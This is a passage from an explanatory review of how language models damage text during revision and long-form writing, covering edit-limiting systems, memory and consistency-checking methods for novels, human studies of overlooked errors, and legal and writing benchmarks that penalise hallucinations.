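Other differences make the test easier than real revision. Its instructions are precise and complete, whereas people often explain what they want over several messages. Laban and colleagues expect longer conversations to increase the damage. But the test doesn't let a writer read each version and fix errors before the next edit builds on them.

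These differences make the exact percentages a poor guide to everyday revision, but the mechanism applies better. Whenever a model writes out a whole document to change part of it, it can alter any other part, and the next revision starts from the altered text.

### When a model polishes prose

Many writers want only better grammar and smoother sentences. But a model can also shift the meaning, such as by turning "should consider extending" into "should extend", or make changes that nobody wanted. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how often each happens.

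They compared GPT-4, which rewrote each paragraph in full, with their own system, RLDE, which can make only small edits. For each sentence, RLDE either does nothing or picks a span of at most five tokens and deletes it, replaces it or adds words to it. It can make at most five edits per paragraph. A small language model supplies any new words. RLDE learned by trial and error, with rewards for making text easier to read, more fluent and more grammatical, and penalties for changing the meaning or cutting too much.

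Three language specialists rated the results for 200 paragraphs without knowing which system had produced each one. The paragraphs came from short essays, three-quarters of them by English learners. The specialists also rated GECToR, an older grammar corrector that changes individual tokens. The figures are average ratings out of 5, except in the last row.

| Measure | GPT-4 | RLDE | GECToR |
|---|---|---|---|
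| Meaning preserved | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Grammar | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Fluency | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Overall quality | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Unnecessary edits | 22.1% | 12.4% | 18.5% |

An edit counted as unnecessary if it made a sentence worse, changed what the author intended or brought no clear benefit. At these rates, about 11 of every 50 changes by GPT-4 were unnecessary, compared with 6 of every 50 by RLDE. The number of unwanted changes on a page also depends on how many edits each system makes.

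GPT-4 changed the meaning more, although it had instructions to preserve the exact meaning and not to delete key details. The raters still preferred its work overall because the grammar and fluency were better. That trade-off may be good for a learner's essay, but it would be bad for the charity's recommendations, because the trustees have agreed on their wording.

An automatic measure of meaning ranked the two systems in the opposite order from the human raters, with 0.95 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for RLDE. It compares embedding vectors, which can be very similar for two sentences even if one has lost a "not" or a "may". The disagreement fits Laban and colleagues' finding that general measures of similarity miss important damage.

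RLDE's results depend on more than the small size of its edits. When Parkar and colleagues trained it without the penalty for changing the meaning, it learned to make text easier to read by cutting it. It deleted nearly half of each passage, still a few tokens at a time, and its automatic score for preserving meaning fell from 0.93 to 0.62. GECToR, which also works token by token, made unnecessary edits at a rate closer to GPT-4's than to RLDE's. Limiting the size of each edit seems to help most when something also limits the total change.

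The comparison with GPT-4 is badly out of date. The study used a version from June 2023, so its 22.1% can't be taken as the rate for a current model. The essays were also short, averaging about 245 tokens, and each system edited them only once, so the study can't show how the two approaches compare after repeated polishing or on a long report. Its more lasting result is that a revision can read better and still be further from what the author meant.

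### Rewriting, replacing and tracking changes

A writer can limit the damage by asking the model to replace only the passages that need to change. In a full rewrite, the model generates every sentence again, including those that should stay the same. In a targeted replacement, it supplies only the old passage and the new one, and software swaps them without changing the rest of the document.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a report has 150 sentences, five need changing, and the model has a 0.1% chance of damaging any sentence it writes out. If the model rewrites the whole report, the chance that it damages at least one sentence is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. If it writes out only the five sentences, the chance is about 0.5%. Over ten such revisions, the chances rise to about 78% and 5%. DELEGATE-52 showed that real damage comes in larger, less regular pieces, but text that the model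 doesn't write out is still safe from it.

Targeted replacement, by contrast, can miss text that ought to change. When two more schools join the charity's scheme, replacing "14 schools" in the introduction doesn't correct the section on staffing. The writer needs to search the whole report for "14" and "fourteen", and for totals that depend on the number. Some jobs, such as reorganising an argument or changing a novel from first to third person, affect nearly every paragraph, so a full rewrite may be unavoidable.

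Tracked changes show every insertion and deletion so that the writer can accept or reject each one, but they don't stop the model from making bad changes. If an application returns only a clean new version, a word processor's comparison function can usually produce the same display. A comparison would have marked the deletion of "consider" in the charity's shortened report.

The display is most useful when there are few changes. If the model has reworded every sentence, a changed figure is easy to overlook among the markings. Rosenbaum's book went through more than 4,000 tracked changes and still reached print with false quotations. Writers can make the comparison easier to read by asking the model for as few corrections as possible. They can also ask for a separate list of suggested changes and apply them themselves.

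Comparing each version with the last one that a person checked in full will reveal damage that has built up since. If the writer compares the fifth version only with the fourth, an error from the second revision would look like established text, because the comparison shows only the latest changes.

Writers should keep text that must not change out of the draft they ask a model to revise. The charity's writer could replace the agreed recommendations with a marker such as "[recommendations here]" before asking for a revision, then paste the original wording back afterwards. The same method protects quotations, tables of figures and legal wording. If the model needs to read any of these passages to revise the surrounding text, she can supply them separately as reference material and still restore the originals herself.

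## Can outlines, summaries and memory keep a long text consistent?

Outlines, summaries and memory systems can make a long text more consistent, but none prevents all contradictions. In one test on stories of 100,000 words, replacing a running summary with a structured record of facts cut reported contradictions by 23% with one model and 39% with another. The evidence that such a record works better than putting the whole text in a large context window is much weaker.

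### Outlines

Suppose a winch crushes the harbourmaster's left hand in chapter 2 of a novel, leaving two fingers unable to bend. In chapter 11, a surgeon repairs one of them. In chapter 20, the harbourmaster has to haul in a rope during a storm, but the writer's request for that scene doesn't mention the hand. The model will get the scene right only if a record of the injury has been stored and reaches it.

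An outline is the simplest aid. For long stories, Wan and Chen had a model write a premise of about 300 words, then a synopsis, a division into acts, and a list of chapters with a title, description and target length for each. A 100,000-word story had 40 chapters. The outline did not change once writing began, and the model received all of it before every chapter.

If the harbourmaster's hand injury was part of the plan, the outline will always include it. But if the model made it up while writing chapter 2, the outline won't include it, and the harbourmaster may haul the rope with two good hands in chapter 20. Some systems revise the outline as they go, which helps with major events but rarely with small details such as injured fingers.

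### Running summaries

A running summary carries forward details that arose during the writing. After each chapter, the model writes a new summary from the old one and that chapter. It then writes the next chapter from the outline and the new summary, without seeing any of the earlier prose.

The first summary probably includes the injury. But by chapter 20, the model has written 18 summaries since the accident. It could shorten "Two fingers on the left hand will not bend" to "an injured hand" and then "old injuries", or drop the detail during a few chapters that don't involve the hand. Even if each summary had a 97% chance of keeping the exact detail, it would have only a 58% chance of lasting through all 18.

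Wan and Chen traced this kind of drift in real output. In one fantasy story, a magic stone sings in two early chapters when the hero meets an ally. In later summaries, the singing became humming and pulsing, and one included the statement that the stone "has never sung". The next chapter described it singing for the first time in ages. The summary containing that statement was 2,644 words long and had no word limit, so the cause was rewording rather than lack of space.

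Dr Vale's birth year in the videotape novel changed in the same way. A summary turned it into "approximately 1963", and the model then invented a precise date, 6 February 1963, for a later chapter.

### A record of characters, events and promises

Wan and Chen's own system, NSTAgent, replaces the summary with a record in three parts:

- An entry for each character gives their location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions, and physical and emotional condition.
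- A list of past events covers anything that is missing from the outline and might matter later.
- A list of unfinished business includes planted clues and promised confrontations, which the model removes once the story has dealt with them.

After each chapter, the model updates only the entries that have changed and leaves the rest unchanged. Before writing, it can also search the earlier chapters or reread some of them in full.

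With this method, the harbourmaster's entry mentions two stiff fingers from chapter 2 and one from chapter 11. The model receives the entry in chapter 20 even though the request doesn't mention the hand. The method can still fail if the model leaves the fingers out of the entry in chapter 2, or drops them later when it rewrites the entry for another reason.

The table compares the two methods, using the same outlines. The figures show how many contradictions per 10,000 words the judge model counted near the end of each story.

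| Story length (words) | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

The record made no difference to Luna's short stories but helped more as the stories got longer, while it helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash at every length. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's longest stories, it halved contradictions about characters' memories and appearance and cut confusion over names by three-quarters. Luna made as many errors about characters' appearance with the record as with the summary, so the record may not keep physical details consistent with every model. Earlier tests showed that the judge flags many false contradictions, and it comes from the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison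 between methods is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

Access to the original chapters mattered about as much as the record did. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.4 to 9.4. Keeping the record but removing the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8. Without the record, the model looked up earlier text 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more mistakes.

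A record preserves errors as well as facts. In a horror story by the model Luna, a bishop called Armitage in the opening chapter became Haldane a few chapters later. Luna entered the new name in the record and used it from then on. The judge reported 15 contradictions in that story, compared with six in the version written from a summary. Luna could have searched for the original name, but it hardly ever searched. A writer who keeps such a record should therefore check each new entry against its source chapter and the existing entries.

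### Graphs and searches of earlier chapters

*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that stores facts as links between people, places, objects and events. Each link also records the chapter it came from, the supporting passage, and the range of chapters for which it holds. The graph would store "two stiff fingers" for chapters 2 to 10 and "one stiff finger" from chapter 11 onwards. A scene in chapter 20 needs the second fact, while a flashback to chapter 6 needs the first.

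To find relevant facts, the software ranks the entries by how well their words and meaning match the request, then adds whatever is directly linked to the best matches. A request that names the harbourmaster can therefore retrieve the fact about the injured hand. An ordinary search might instead return a rope scene from chapter 6, where two fingers are still stiff.

Some graphs also separate what is true from what each character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it to a hollow book while he is away. A system that stores only the key's current location may have Leo go straight to the book. The paper's system also stores Leo's false belief, so he looks in the drawer first. With this system, GPT-5's stories had about half the error density of those it wrote with Graphiti, a general-purpose graph memory, even though Graphiti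 supplied nearly twice as much text.

Saifullah and colleagues tested their graph on answering questions about novels, not on writing. The 176 questions covered five serialised books, and each question required evidence from at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them using only the material each method supplied.

| Material supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passages from an ordinary search | 18% |
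| Facts from Graphiti | 57% |
| Facts from the new graph | 90% |
| All the chapters so far | 85% |
| Only the chapters containing the evidence | 100% |

Ordinary search did badly partly because the researchers had discarded questions that a single retrieved passage could answer. On a separate set of 576 questions about public-domain books, search scored 31% and the new graph scored 63%.

Removing the graph's specialised labels, such as those for promises and revelations, did not reduce accuracy. Selecting the right facts mattered much more. When the software supplied the same stored facts in chapter order instead of searching them, accuracy fell to 36%, because a size limit cut off almost everything after the first three chapters. A writer with a long file of notes could have the same problem if an application reads only the beginning.

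### How ConWriter checks each scene

The methods so far give the model earlier facts but don't check whether it uses them. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each scene before the story continues.

The fixed part of ConWriter's record holds the premise, the rules of the story's world, the characters' lasting attributes, the style and the writer's instructions. The changing part holds events, the current state of people and objects, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

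Before each scene, the software selects the relevant entries and sets three kinds of condition. For the storm in chapter 20, they might be:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Must be true before the scene | One finger of the harbourmaster's left hand will not bend |
| Must be true after it | The boat is tied to the quay |
| Must not happen | The harbourmaster makes a fist with the left hand |

The model then drafts the scene, and the software calculates a violation score:

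V = V_before + V_after + V_forbidden + V_other

The first three terms count the conditions the draft breaks. The last term is a weighted count of other errors in the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. If the boat is still adrift at the end and the harbourmaster has made a fist, V is at least 2.

ConWriter accepts a scene only when V is 0. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentences that caused the conflict, and the software checks the scene again. ConWriter rejects the scene after a set number of failed attempts. Only accepted scenes enter the story and update the record, so a mistake the software catches can't mislead the model later. But the software may miss the mistake if the conditions don't mention the hand.

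The software also gives each sentence a risk score based on how uncertain the model was when choosing its words. If the model's developer doesn't provide those probabilities, the software makes a rougher estimate from the variety of words and the punctuation. It combines the scores for a scene as follows:

r = α × average + β × maximum + γ × spike

Here "spike" measures sudden jumps in risk, and the Greek letters are weights. A high total leads to more checking and repair but doesn't count as an error by itself. This is close to the uncertainty alarm that ConStory-Bench suggested but did not test.

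### What ConWriter achieved

Li, Yang and colleagues used 20 requests from ConStory-Bench and set minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. They compared ConWriter with direct writing, which has no such checks, and with DOME, an earlier system that develops its outline as it writes and retrieves facts from a graph. The table shows errors per 10,000 words for the shortest and longest settings. The numbers in brackets are approximate totals for all 20 stories, calculated from the published error rates and story lengths.

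| Model and minimum length | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 3,000 | 0.17 (1) | 0.85 (6) | 0.04 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3,000 | 1.07 (10) | 0.70 (5) | 0.13 (1) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 3,000 | 0 (0) | 0.13 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 12,000 | 0.33 (8) | 0.33 (8) | 0.16 (5 or 6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12,000 | 0.66 (16) | 0.74 (18) | 0.33 (8) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 12,000 | 0.08 (2) | 0.04 (1) | 0.03 (1) |

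Averaged over the three models, ConWriter's error density was 86% lower than direct writing's at 3,000 words and 51% lower at 12,000. The evidence is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which made about ten errors with direct writing and one with ConWriter in the 3,000-word stories, and 16 and eight in the 12,000-word stories.

The other results are weaker than the percentages suggest. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the paper reports a 79% reduction, but each method had only one counted error. ConWriter's was in a story of about 14,000 words and the other method's was in a story of about 3,000, so dividing by length made ConWriter look almost five times better. The checker, o4-mini, had missed 45% of planted errors in an earlier test.

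To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write the short stories again. The density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing part of the record, to 0.68 without the structured checks, and to 0.55 without the risk scores. All three seem to help, but the comparison is less exact because the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long as the full system's. The researchers did not test ConWriter without sentence-level repair, so we don't know how much that step contributes.

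On a sample of five requests, ConWriter's checks raised token use to about three times that of direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, eight times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times with GPT-5.4-nano. ConWriter also failed with GPT-5 at the two longer settings. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place or fixed them but missed the required length. A strong model may therefore need fewer corrections at a time, or a person to decide which ones matter.

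### Why SuperWriter and DOME did not beat plain models

Extra planning and memory don't always help. In the original ConStory-Bench results, Li, Guo and colleagues reported 0.674 errors per 10,000 words for SuperWriter, which has a model review and revise its own work, and 1.033 for DOME. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had lower error rates without any such system.

That ranking compares complete systems, so a weak model could make a good method look bad. Wan and Chen ran DOME and direct writing on the same models, so their results are more informative. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME's 10,000-word stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 for stories written in one pass. With Luna, the figures were 11.4 and 8.0. Because DOME is expensive, its figures come from only 20 stories per model, compared with 100 for direct writing, but the gaps are large.

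With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME produced more than three times as many confused names as direct writing and more than six times as many shifts in style. These errors may come from writing the story in parts. A model that writes a story in one pass has every earlier sentence in its context window. DOME instead supplies an outline and some retrieved facts for each part in place of the full earlier text, so a part can easily begin with a slightly different name or voice.

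DOME also retrieves facts by matching names, which may miss facts a scene needs, and it doesn't track what the story has set up but not yet resolved. Li, Yang and colleagues add that planning and memory can stabilize a weaker model's writing but interfere with a stronger model's if nothing checks the results.

The two teams must have set up DOME, or counted its model calls, very differently. Wan and Chen recorded about 3,500 calls per story, most of them to maintain the graph, while Li, Yang and colleagues recorded 16 to 32. This may be why DOME did so much worse in one study than the other.

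### Compaction and context editing

Chat and programming tools use similar methods to manage long sessions. *Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarise the session when it reaches a fixed size. This is a running summary that the software updates only when space runs short. If the context fills up in chapter 15, one sentence of that summary may be the only information the model still has about the hand.

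Wang and colleagues found that compaction drops most standing instructions. It is therefore safer for a writer to keep the style sheet and list of facts in a separate file, and supply them again after each compaction, than to rely on the summary to carry them.

Context editing removes or shortens individual pieces of text instead of summarising everything at once. Deng and colleagues trained two models to do this themselves. The software divides the context into numbered blocks, and the model can output three kinds of edit. "Drop" deletes blocks, "rewrite" replaces a block, usually with shorter text, and "append" adds a note. The software applies the edits before the model continues.

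A novelist's assistant could use these edits to drop an abandoned draft, reduce ten pages of research on hand surgery to two lines, and add a note about the stiff finger. The edits would leave every other block unchanged, which is an advantage over a summary.

In tests on programming and terminal tasks, one model's average success rate was 53.9% with context editing, compared with 48.3% with ordinary compaction, and it used 36% fewer tokens. The other model improved from 52.4% to 56.9% and used 15% fewer tokens. When the researchers trained the first model to make the same edits through external tools, its success rate was 47.3%. This suggests that adding editing commands to an existing chat application might not be enough.

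These results may not carry over to prose, because the models learned from recorded programming and terminal sessions when to delete text. Another model reviewed each session and marked a block as safe to edit only after identifying the event that made it no longer needed. Software then checked whether distinctive details from the block, such as file names and line numbers, appeared again later. A test log is usually no longer needed once the programmer has fixed the fault, but a character's injury can go unmentioned for many chapters and still matter, and it has no file name to search for. A model trained on programming sessions could easily treat chapter 2 as no longer needed, so a full copy of the manuscript should always exist outside the chat.

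### Memory or a larger context window?

Current context windows can hold most novels, so a writer could skip these systems and supply all the earlier chapters every time. For a single novel, this need not cost more. Suppose a 100,000-word novel has 40 chapters of 2,500 words, or about 3,333 tokens each. Before writing each chapter, the model reads all the earlier ones, which gives a total of

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) × 3,333 = 780 × 3,333 ≈ 2.6 million tokens

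With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Wan and Chen's running summary used 2.3 million input tokens for a story of that length. Their record used 7.5 million because the software resent the record at every step. The complete story cost $1.39 with the summary and $1.32 with the record. At the same prices, reading 2.6 million tokens would cost at most $0.57, plus output. This cost advantage disappears in much longer works, because doubling the number of chapters roughly quadruples the number of tokens to read.

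In Saifullah and colleagues' test, the model scored 90% with the graph's selection and 85% with the full text, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper puts the selection at about 12,000 tokens and the full text at about 80,000. Elsewhere, it gives the selection's limit as 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens, so the selection may save more tokens than the paper claims. The model answered every question correctly when given only the relevant chapters, which shows that the surrounding text interfered.

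The nearest comparison for writing is at 10,000 words, where a model writing in one pass has the whole story in its context window. Luna's one-pass stories had 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 6.7 with the summary and 6.8 with the record. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates were 9.3, 9.2 and 6.4. But the one-pass stories also had no separate outline, so memory may not explain the difference. For longer stories, Wan and Chen did not test the obvious alternative of writing chapter by chapter with the outline and all the earlier prose.

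A writer can use both. If the manuscript fits in the model's context window, the writer can provide all of it, then a short list of the facts that the next scene depends on, then the request. The list makes the stiff finger hard to overlook, and the full text supplies details that nobody thought to list.

### Reports and manuals

The main tests of ConWriter, NSTAgent and the graph systems all use fiction. Wan and Chen mention DeepWriter, a system that writes book-length non-fiction from retrieved sources, but do not include it in their comparison.

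A record should suit a report well, because a report has fewer important facts than a novel, and they are easier to state. The breakfast charity's record might list 16 schools in the scheme, a cost of £1.85 per breakfast excluding staff time, and "pupils" as the report's term. Each entry could include its source, so that a wrong figure is easy to trace.

Revision remains a problem because most of these systems use the record to guide new text and rarely correct earlier text. NSTAgent's models could fix earlier chapters but did so an average of only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story. If the charity's writer updates the number of schools in the record, the next section will be right, but the finished sections will still contain the old number.

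## How closely do the tests resemble real writing?

Few tests resemble the work of a writer who drafts a long document with a model and then revises it several times. Experiments with people mostly use short texts, and many don't count factual errors in the finished version. Tests on long texts usually don't involve people. The most useful evidence comes from law and medicine, where researchers look for invented details because a single one can do harm.

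### Law students and their hallucinations

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students were given six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources.

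LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent both improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

The researchers also counted hallucinations in the completed assignments. They found 11 in work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent and four without AI. If every student finished every assignment, each group completed about 254, so the highest rate, o1-preview's, was about one hallucination per 23 assignments.

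Counts this small can differ considerably by chance. Vincent's maker, vLex, announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool hallucinated less than humans, but the difference was one hallucination. The gap between the two tools, three hallucinations versus 11, is more convincing, though chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. The tools also used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

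The count doesn't measure how many fabrications the students caught before they finished. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time when nobody corrected their answers. The students' checking may explain part of the difference, but the tools, tasks and counting methods also differed.

Results also become outdated quickly. In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) found that students worked much faster with GPT-4, but that the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

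### Do writers notice planted errors?

Researchers can plant errors in a model's suggestions to measure what writers let through. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter of about 300 words. When participants asked for help, an assistant offered up to five ways to continue, two of which contained a deliberate grammar or spelling mistake. In interviews, participants said they had noticed mistakes and none described leaving one in, but the records of their work suggest that some did.

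Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it worked, and they accepted more faulty suggestions and produced letters with more errors. The researchers had expected the opposite, as had been the case in their eight-person pilot, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, it doesn't support the idea that understanding language models makes people better at checking their output.

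A wrong date, unlike a spelling mistake, can't be spotted from the text alone. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes two experiments on factual errors, using GPT-4 and a writing tool called InkSync. In one, 52 people adapted travel agency emails of 100 to 250 words for particular customers and destinations. Their mistakes included recommending a zoo that had closed in 2017. Major errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational assistant, compared with 6% of those edited by hand or with a simple text checker.

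People with a conversational assistant also added about twice as many recommendations, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The risk of error per recommendation was therefore roughly the same. A writer who accepts more detail from a model has more to check, even if each detail is as reliable as one they would have found themselves.

The other experiment tested three InkSync features with 35 people, using an assistant that the researchers had set up to produce more inaccuracies. InkSync warned people when an edit added new information, suggested web searches to verify it, and later highlighted everything they had accepted from the model.

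To give the warning, a model only has to detect that the writer didn't supply a statement, without judging whether it is true. GPT-4's labels for new information matched a person's on 195 of 200 edits. In the breakfast charity's report, this kind of warning could have flagged the invented £2.40 before anyone looked up the real cost.

Asking people to think about a model's approach can help too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting faulty output) the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed.

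These experiments are still unusual. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier research on overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer, which a person can accept or reject as a whole. But a draft can be mostly right and still have one bad sentence.

### Essays whose meaning changed

Some studies of writers measure meaning instead of factual accuracy. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini as much or as little as they liked. Essays by the heaviest users were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position.

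That comparison isn't fully randomised, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the model. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of their essay. People without a strong opinion may have relied on it more, in which case their essays would have been more neutral anyway.

A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three small commercial models. As measured by embeddings, the models changed the meaning more than the students had, even when told to correct only the grammar.

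One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion, so the argument contradicted itself. The edit also dropped the "perhaps". The researchers didn't count how often such reversals happened, and embeddings can't distinguish a reversed argument from a harmless change of style.

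Research with novelists and other creative writers often examines questions other than hallucination and lost context. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues (2024) had 13 creative writers each write a short story with a tool that highlights text from a model. The tool helped them feel that they controlled the story and that it was their own. Both matter to authors, but a writer can feel in control of a story even if it contradicts itself.

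### Errors in published articles and medical notes

Audits of finished work come closer to ordinary writing, because nobody set the task for an experiment. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes an audit by Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and other new contributors write for Wikipedia. Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of the staff spent a month checking them by hand.

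Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Content failures also far outnumbered reference failures in HalluHard when the models could search the web. The staff didn't check the other 2,900 articles in the same way, so we can't tell from the audit how much worse the flagged ones were. But many contributors had clearly added text without comparing it with its sources.

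Wiki Education now asks contributors to quote the paragraph that supports each claim before flagged text can return to Wikipedia, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). This makes the person who used the model responsible for checking the text, and any claim without a supporting paragraph is immediately rejected.

Studies rarely count how many people catch the same false statement, but *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* does. In an audit of 50 drafts, one described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each prepared a note from that draft. Five removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts omitted something, but the physicians' own handwritten or typed notes lacked the same items 58% of the time, so the omissions were probably minor.

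Physicians often make few changes to AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they changed a median of 9% of the words across 960 notes drafted from recorded consultations, and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Without a count of errors, nobody can tell whether the unchanged notes were accurate or physicians hadn't checked them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared real drafts with the final versions.

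Human checking clearly can reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. Physicians also have an advantage over many writers because they were present at the visit the notes describe. Someone who asks a model to summarise a report they haven't read has no memory of it to compare with the draft.

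### What surveys and personal accounts add

Surveys measure whether people find a tool useful, not whether it is accurate. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in a form each time they used AI, and 87% of the 102 responses called it helpful. Students mostly described using it to find sources, spot gaps in articles and correct grammar. No one reported using AI to draft text. The form was anonymous, but students who had broken the rules were unlikely to say so, and students can't report errors they didn't notice.

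Personal accounts give more detail about a single job. In early 2025, Hlava, who runs a publishing technology company, asked three chatbots to improve a seven-paragraph article and add statistics and references. Claude changed the conclusion and added opinions that Hlava doesn't hold. ChatGPT kept the argument but supplied 22 citations that Hlava couldn't trace, and Gemini at first left out the article's two main topics. The tools were free versions, the requests were loosely worded, and Hlava didn't expect errors until noticing the first few. The account shows that one short request can lead to invented material, altered meaning and lost content, but not how often this happens.

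### What writing benchmarks reward

Developers usually compare models' writing using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and scoring rules. *WritingBench* (2025) contains 1,239 requests in 100 fields, from advertising to law. One model generates separate criteria for each request, and another scores the answer against them. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that each request has five criteria and that the scoring model agrees with people 83% of the time on qualities such as style, format and length.

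Arena-Write has 100 requests from users and scores a model by how often its answers beat those of other models (*From Coarse to Fine*, 2026). LongBench-Write tests whether a model can keep a text of more than 10,000 words coherent and on its theme. HelloBench focuses on practical requests. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 judged the answers for LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o judged those for HelloBench.

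A judge might notice a false date or a changed name and lower the score. But these procedures don't include looking up each claim or comparing every scene with earlier ones, as HalluHard and ConStory-Bench do for the errors they test. A fluent article with an invented source could therefore score well. The benchmarks are reasonable evidence that a model can follow a brief and write at length, but weak evidence that its writing is fit to publish unchecked.

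### When one hallucination costs all the marks

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, uses stricter grading in its Legal Agent Benchmark. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a task in which an AI agent reviews eight contracts and other files for a $458 million acquisition, then drafts a memo. The memo must meet all 57 criteria to get any credit.

In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a document also loses all credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on an important point. Artificial Analysis introduced the rule because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. The table shows some results from early December 2026, with each model at its highest setting.

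| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Scores are low mainly because a document has to meet every criterion. A model with an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet them all less than 4% of the time. The leading score is higher than this estimate because real failures cluster in the harder tasks.

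Artificial Analysis doesn't publish scores without the hallucination rule, so the rule's exact effect is unknown. Comparing the results with July's, when Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, wouldn't isolate it, because the tasks, criteria and judges have changed as well. But the rule probably matters a lot for some models. Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15 and still came tenth. At its rate, responses to the 120 tasks would contain about 200 material hallucinations, compared with about four for the leader.

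Vals AI runs Harvey's tasks without that rule. On its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Meta's Wonder completed 23.75% of the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.25%. Artificial Analysis applies the rule, and there GPT-6.2 Astra leads Wonder by 15.0% to 10.0%. Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores because the software and judges differ, but the reversal is what one would expect if Wonder's documents contain more inventions.

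For a writer choosing a model, this is far more informative than a style score. But the agents still work alone, so no lawyer reads a first draft, asks for changes and checks whether the second draft kept everything else.

### Can a model judge a long text?

Nearly all the large tests use models as judges. Artificial Analysis averages the scores of three judges, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, and found that they barely favoured their own companies' models. That source of bias is therefore small, but all three judges can still miss the same errors.

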